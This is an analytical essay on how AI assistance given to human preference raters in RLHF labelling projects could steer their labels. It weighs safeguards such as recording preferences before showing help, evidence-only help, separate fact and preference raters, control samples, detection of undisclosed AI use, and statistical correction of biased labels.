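A rule against opinions would not stop an assistant from influencing preferences, because true statements can influence them too. The number of statements on each side probably matters, so showing raters ten facts about one answer and two about the other could accidentally favour one of them. Raters are also unlikely to filter out an assistant's false statements on their own.

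When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting changes in people's views, but it doesn't prevent the AI from influencing labels, because raters enter them immediately after reading the help.

### Recording the preference before showing the help

The simplest safeguard is to have raters choose first and see the AI's help afterwards. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) used this order to collect 3,516 judgments from 599 people about emails and messages that AI agents had written for their users. In one case, an aid worker asked an agent to send a logistics officer a list of households that needed extra rations. One version of the email included only what the officer needed, while the other added the families' medical details.

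For each pair, raters marked whether either message leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the message they preferred, and explained why. The page showed an AI-generated comparison only after they had done this. The comparison listed the information in each message and what appeared in only one of them. The AI had instructions not to judge what was private or relevant. Raters could then revise their labels, their preference and their explanation.

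In their detailed description of this procedure, Tamber and colleagues don't say how often raters revised anything. That figure would show how much difference the comparison made. The nearest substitute is the MT-Bench experiment, in which raters were willing to change 34% of the choices that conflicted with GPT-4's. Raters would probably change fewer choices after a comparison that gave no verdict.

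A list from the AI can influence a rater's preference even if it doesn't include a verdict. In a screenshot of the rating page, the AI's comparison mentions that one email copied in a school nurse, although the user hadn't asked for this. It also highlights the words "financial difficulties". Both details were in the emails, and a careful rater might find the reminder useful. But a rater who had already noticed them and thought them harmless might reconsider because the AI singled them out.

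Asking for a preference before showing the AI's comparison also protects that preference less when raters judge several pairs in a row. Each of these raters judged six pairs and saw the AI's comparison after each one. By the second pair, a rater had already seen what sort of detail the AI listed and could start looking for the same things, so five of the six initial preferences could be affected. A project could avoid this by collecting all six preferences before showing any help, but raters would then have to reread every pair.

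The main drawback of recording the preference first is that it may rest on a factual mistake. In the hypothetical example, 58% of raters without help chose B, while 66% of those who saw the leaflet's limit chose A. A reward model trained on the preferences recorded without help would score B higher, even though it contains the dangerous dose. Tamber and colleagues' raters had a related problem, because they saw the two messages but not the records the agent had written them from. They noticed an omission mostly when the other message included the missing information.

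If the project trains on revised preferences instead, it corrects these mistakes but again allows the AI to steer raters. It should therefore keep both the original and revised preferences, along with a correctness label from before the help. Suppose a rater marked B's limit as wrong at the start, preferred B anyway, and switched to A after reading the AI's material. The rater had already judged the limit correctly, so the help can't have corrected a mistake about it. If many raters switched like this, the project would have good reason to suspect steering, though some would have changed their minds on a second look even without help.

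This check works better than asking raters why they switched, since the people in Krügel and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell how much advice had influenced them. But it makes the task longer. It may also miss some corrections, because raters who have just written a reason for their choice may defend it even after learning that it was wrong.

### Showing only evidence

Showing raters quotations without a verdict worked best in Jain and colleagues' first test, but the raters judged only facts, so the test doesn't show whether quotations would have changed their preferences. The persuasion experiments suggest that they sometimes would, since facts and evidence persuaded people most.

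A project can limit the assistant's influence on raters' preferences. It could require a word-for-word quotation from the source for every factual claim in both answers, shown in the order the claims appear. It could also cap the length of each quotation and leave out bold type and ticks. The assistant would still choose the source and the passage, but not which claims to discuss.

These restrictions have drawbacks. Raters have to read quotations for dozens of claims that nobody doubts, and may miss the one that matters. Giving each answer the same amount of space would be even worse, because an answer with five errors could look as sound as an answer with none. Without a verdict to explain the quotations, raters can also misread them, so some mistakes that a verdict would have corrected will stay in the overall rating.

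### Using different raters for facts and preferences

The strictest safeguard is to give the two jobs to different people. Fact raters check the claims with AI help, and preference raters choose between the answers without seeing the AI's output, so it can't influence their choice.

Having one rater check the facts and another choose the preferred response costs more because both have to read every pair. If a pair takes three minutes to read, five to check and two to choose between, one rater needs ten minutes and two raters need thirteen in total. The extra 30% may be affordable, especially if preference raters don't need fact-checking skills.

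A more serious drawback is that nobody gives an informed overall rating. The fact raters report that B's limit is wrong, and the preference raters, most of whom haven't noticed the error, report that they like B. Neither group has said whether B's kindness makes up for the error. Hosking and colleagues ran into this problem when they had different people mark errors and score quality. The developers would have to weigh B's kindness against the error themselves, which is a value judgment they may have hired raters to make.

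To avoid this, preference raters could compare only answers that the fact raters have found equally accurate. Their choices would then give no information about how to trade accuracy against other qualities, and the project would have to discard many of its pairs.

Another option is to pass on the fact raters' findings in a fixed form, such as "Answer B says ten tablets. The leaflet says eight." Preference raters would learn about the error without reading anything the AI had written, and could decide for themselves how much it mattered. A fixed form leaves little room for emphasis, but someone still has to decide which errors to report. If the fact raters relied too much on the AI, a false correction could also reach every preference rater, and they would have no evidence to question it.

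## How would a labelling project apply and enforce the rule?

A project could apply the rule by listing every judgment on its rating form and stating what AI help, if any, raters may use for each. Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer3 describe a realistic form to use as an example. Raters tick boxes for particular problems, score each answer on five scales, rank the two answers and write reasons. HelpSteer3 banned raters from using language models, so the permissions below are an illustration and not its policy.

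| Part of the form | Kind of judgment | Permitted AI help |
|---|---|---|
| "Contains incorrect information" box | Correctness | Evidence, or a verdict if the AI has proved more accurate than raters on similar items |
| "Outdated as of July 2024" box | Correctness | The same |
| "Key information is missing" box | Mixed | The project's default for mixed judgments |
| "Contains unwarranted refusal" box | Mixed | The same default |
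| Overall helpfulness and ranking | Mixed | The same default |
| Written reasons | Either | None |
| An extra question: which answer would you rather receive? | Preference | None |

All four boxes belong to one field, so the project has to set a permission for each box. The last row is an addition, because the form has no question about preference alone.

MultiPref's form would be easier to adapt. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), raters gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, plus an overall preference. A project could allow AI help with truthfulness alone, but it would still need a default for the other three.

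### Two defaults for mixed judgments

The stricter default is to bar AI help whenever a judgment mixes facts and values, but raters may then miss a factual error and reward a false answer. Hosking and colleagues found that their raters missed errors most often in assertive answers. Recruiting more raters won't fix this bias, which would push a reward model towards confident falsehoods.

The alternative is to allow evidence-only help. Raters would then catch more errors, but the choice of quotations could steer them.

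Which risk is greater depends on how often the answers contain errors. Suppose 15% of pairs contain an error that would change the rater's choice, raters miss 60% of these errors, and quotations reveal half of the ones they miss. Evidence would then correct 4.5% of the labels, so it would do more good than harm if it also steered 2% of them. But if only 2% of pairs contained such an error, as might be true of creative writing, evidence would correct 0.6% of the labels, and the same 2% steering would do more harm than good.

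A project could therefore use different defaults for different prompts. This calculation treats a missed error and a steered label as equally bad, which is a value judgment too. For medical answers, most developers would probably accept a lot of steering to avoid rewarding a dangerous dose.

### Recording the help and measuring its effect

For each label, the project should record whether the rater had help, which version of the assistant they used, what it displayed, and whether they changed their label afterwards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper about stress rather than AI, gives a reason to keep these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that shared working conditions could shift many raters' labels in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the bias, but they haven't yet tested this. A shared assistant is a similar condition and much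 easier to log than stress. Datasets often include timestamps, but usually not what raters saw earlier or how long they had been working.

The record shows which labels AI help could have shifted, but not by how much. The project needs a control sample labelled without AI help to estimate the size of the shift. Even a project that bars AI help for preferences needs one, because help with facts can affect the same rater's preferences.

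Suppose a project collects 10,000 comparisons and randomly chooses some raters to work without any AI help, so that 1,000 comparisons come from them. It also asks the assistant which answer is better in every pair, but hides the reply from all raters. Unassisted raters choose the assistant's favourite 60% of the time, and raters who had help with facts choose it 68% of the time. Then

estimated shift = 68% − 60% = 8 percentage points

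This is the same result as if raters had adopted the assistant's choice a fifth of the time, although they never saw it. The earlier formula for adopted suggestions gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%.

With 1,000 control labels, the margin of error is about three points, so the true shift is probably between 5 and 11 points. With 100, the margin would be almost ten points, and the project couldn't tell an eight-point shift from none. These margins assume the labels are independent. If each rater gives 50 labels and those labels are even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the margin for 1,000 control labels roughly doubles to six points. A control group of many people who each label a few pairs is therefore better than a small group who each label many.

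The project should assign help by rater rather than by pair, because help with one pair can affect how a rater judges the next. It should also keep the control group running throughout. Lambert says a typical contract lasts six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration. A control sample taken only in those weeks could soon be out of date, because raters improve with practice, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study.

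The estimate includes every effect of the help, good and bad. An eight-point shift could mean that the assistant steered raters, showed them real errors, or both. Separating these effects requires pairs without errors, like those in the four-group design described earlier.

### What projects tell raters now

Published instructions on AI use vary widely. HelpSteer3's guidelines banned the use of language models and also prohibited copying any AI-generated text. Scale AI and Translated, the companies that managed the raters, took "several measures" to prevent the use of language models. In describing the raters' working conditions, Wang and colleagues don't say what these measures were or whether they worked.

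*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much more permissive policy. Raters had to use a search engine for fact-checking tasks, and they checked code by telling a language model to run it. They could not rely completely on language models and had to make the final judgment themselves. But before they began, a language model had already written, for each pair of answers, a list of the qualities users would want and a guideline for choosing between the two. Raters checked and edited this material, but it still gave them an AI's account of what makes an answer good. Under the proposed rule, that would count as AI help with preferences, even if the rater never opened a chatbot.

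Other instructions ask for a personal view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose raters had to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. They also started conversations about their values, with instructions borrowed from PRISM. The project told them that it relied on their "genuine opinions". These instructions make clear whose view to report, but a rater who read a chatbot's opinion and agreed with it could sincerely believe they had followed them.

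Recruitment platforms add their own rules. Zhang and colleagues report that MultiPref's raters came from Prolific. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd-work site, both explicitly prohibit AI and automated tools. But Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells participants that a study's instructions will say when they can use external sources. A project on Prolific therefore seems free to allow AI help with only part of the work, as long as its instructions are clear.

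For most commercial models, the public doesn't know what raters are told. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common any of these policies is.

### How many people already use AI without saying so?

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model for a text-summarising task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that this task was not typical of survey research. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They concluded that 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk had used AI to write at least one answer.

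These figures include people who used AI only to correct their grammar, since the researchers couldn't distinguish them from people who had AI write everything. The researchers also couldn't independently confirm that any answer came from AI. Still, the gap between the platforms is so large that where a project recruits may matter more than how it words its instructions.

Self-reported rates of AI use fall in between. Xu and Malkin cite a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using a language model. Stanford GSB reports that in another survey, about two-thirds said they had never used a language model for open-ended questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very frequently. People who think of AI use as cheating may not admit to it.

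These figures concern written answers and don't measure how often preference raters ask an AI which answer to choose. Raters might be less tempted to use AI for preferences because clicking a button is easier than writing a paragraph, but comparing two long answers takes several minutes, and a chatbot can do it in seconds.

### Is a partial permission harder to police than a ban?

A rater who is allowed to use a chatbot to check a date can also ask it which answer is better. Monitoring browser activity couldn't distinguish the two uses, because in both cases it would only show that the rater left the page for a minute and came back.

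Detection tools don't solve the enforcement problem. Prolific's checks look for behaviour such as pasting an answer from ChatGPT, and they work only on free-text questions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company's checker correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 by people. But the lead researcher works for Prolific, and the AI in the test completed whole surveys, which is much easier to spot than a person reading a chatbot's verdict and then clicking a button.

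A project can require raters to write a reason for each choice, as HelpSteer3 did, and check whether they pasted it in. This would catch careless cheating, but not a rater who typed a chatbot's argument in their own words or used the chatbot on a phone.

A complete ban has these problems too, but allowing chatbots only for facts adds another. Prolific tells researchers not to use its checks on questions where participants may legitimately consult outside sources, and it doesn't let them reject work because of a check if the study explicitly requires such sources. A project that allowed chatbots for facts would therefore lose one of the few checks available for that part of the form, and would find it harder to prove misuse on the rest.

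Academic peer review has faced a similar problem. ICML, a machine-learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. One banned language models, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search, and the other allowed some uses, including help with understanding a paper (ICML, *LLM Policy*). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explained in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that researchers disagreed strongly about whether AI would improve reviewing or damage it.

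ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke AI rules they had explicitly agreed to. The conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. A forum post, *AI's latest casualty*, complains that under the permissive policy, researchers can't tell whether a reviewer used AI to edit a review or to write all of it. AI use is even harder to detect among raters, because a preference label can be a single click.

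A partial permission is therefore harder to enforce than a ban if raters use their own chatbots. A project could avoid this problem by building the only permitted help into the rating page. Raters could highlight a claim and receive quotations, but would have no box for typing other questions. The project could then enforce the same ban on outside tools as HelpSteer3, including all outside chatbots, while giving raters less reason to break it. Whether raters would cheat less is untested.

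### A complete ban

A complete ban is simple to explain, and it prevents AI help permitted for fact-checking from also influencing raters' preferences. It would still need an exception like ICML's for search engines that show AI summaries. Its main drawback is that raters lose help in catching errors they would otherwise miss, although they can still search for sources themselves.

Asking people not to use AI may work where few use it anyway. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid it, and none appeared to use it, but only 8% usually do, so that could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, the quality of the data fell, so technical barriers can evidently reduce AI use without improving the answers.

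### Open use with disclosure and correction

The opposite policy is to let raters use AI for anything, ask them to disclose it, and correct the labels statistically. This would avoid most policing if raters were honest, but disclosure seems to be uncommon. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 of 100 had noticed AI-generated answers, but only nine of those 44 said that workers had volunteered that they used AI. Only one had explicitly allowed it. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, so workers have good reason not to disclose AI use. A project that wanted honest disclosure would have to promise full pay for assisted work.

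Even if raters honestly disclosed their AI use, the project couldn't tell how much AI had changed the labels. Raters would probably consult it most on difficult pairs, so assisted and unassisted labels would differ even if the AI had no influence. To measure its effect, the project would still need a randomly chosen control group.

A method for the correction comes from Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. It was designed for a large set of labels from AI judges and a small set from people. One version adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Training minimises a "loss", a number that is larger when the model fits the labels badly. The correction works in three steps:

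1. Calculate the loss on the large set, using the AI's labels.
2. On the pairs that people have labelled, calculate the loss once with the AI's labels and once with the human labels. The difference estimates the AI's bias.
3. Subtract that difference from the loss in the first step, and train on the result.

If the two sets contain answers from different models, the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the large set.

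To test this, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of pairs. The last row of the table comes from a separate test, in which a weak AI supplied the biased labels and a stronger AI stood in for people. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, according to an automatic judge.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels from the reference source |
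|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summaries | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the lost performance when labels for summaries and dialogue were reversed at random, but only about 60% when a weak AI chose the labels. The weak-AI test is more relevant to assisted raters, because an AI's influence on them would also follow a pattern, but even that test included no human raters with AI help.

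The method also treats human labels as the accurate reference. If the human raters consulted AI, the method corrects the AI's labels towards theirs without removing the AI's influence on those raters. Xia and colleagues also assume that human labels are independent, which wouldn't hold if raters shared an assistant. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) relies on human labels in the same way. In its method, AI labels every pair and people correct the 6% to 7% of pairs whose labels seem most likely to be wrong. Those pairs couldn't serve as a control sample for the whole dataset because they are chosen for their difficulty.

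Xia and colleagues' arithmetic could still work for assisted raters if a project put their labels in place of the AI's and used unassisted labels as the reference. Suppose assisted raters choose the assistant's favourite in 68% of all pairs. In a random sample of pairs labelled both ways, assisted raters choose it 67% of the time and unassisted raters 60%. The estimated bias is seven percentage points, so the corrected share for the whole dataset is 61%. If raters chose the favourite at the same rate in every pair, correcting that rate from 68% to 61% would reduce the reward model's score gap between the two answers from 0.75 to 0.45.

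Different people would have to label each pair in the control set with and without help, since nobody can forget help they have already seen. Open use with correction would also still require policing the ban, though only in the control group. If a quarter of the control raters secretly used the same help, and it affected them as much as the others, their share would rise from 60% to 62%, and the project would underestimate the shift by two points.

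Unassisted labels are a reasonable reference for plain preferences but less suitable for overall ratings, because unassisted raters miss factual errors. If 68% of assisted raters but only 60% of unassisted raters chose the answer with the right paracetamol dose, correcting the assisted labels towards the unassisted ones would undo some of the improvement from assistance.
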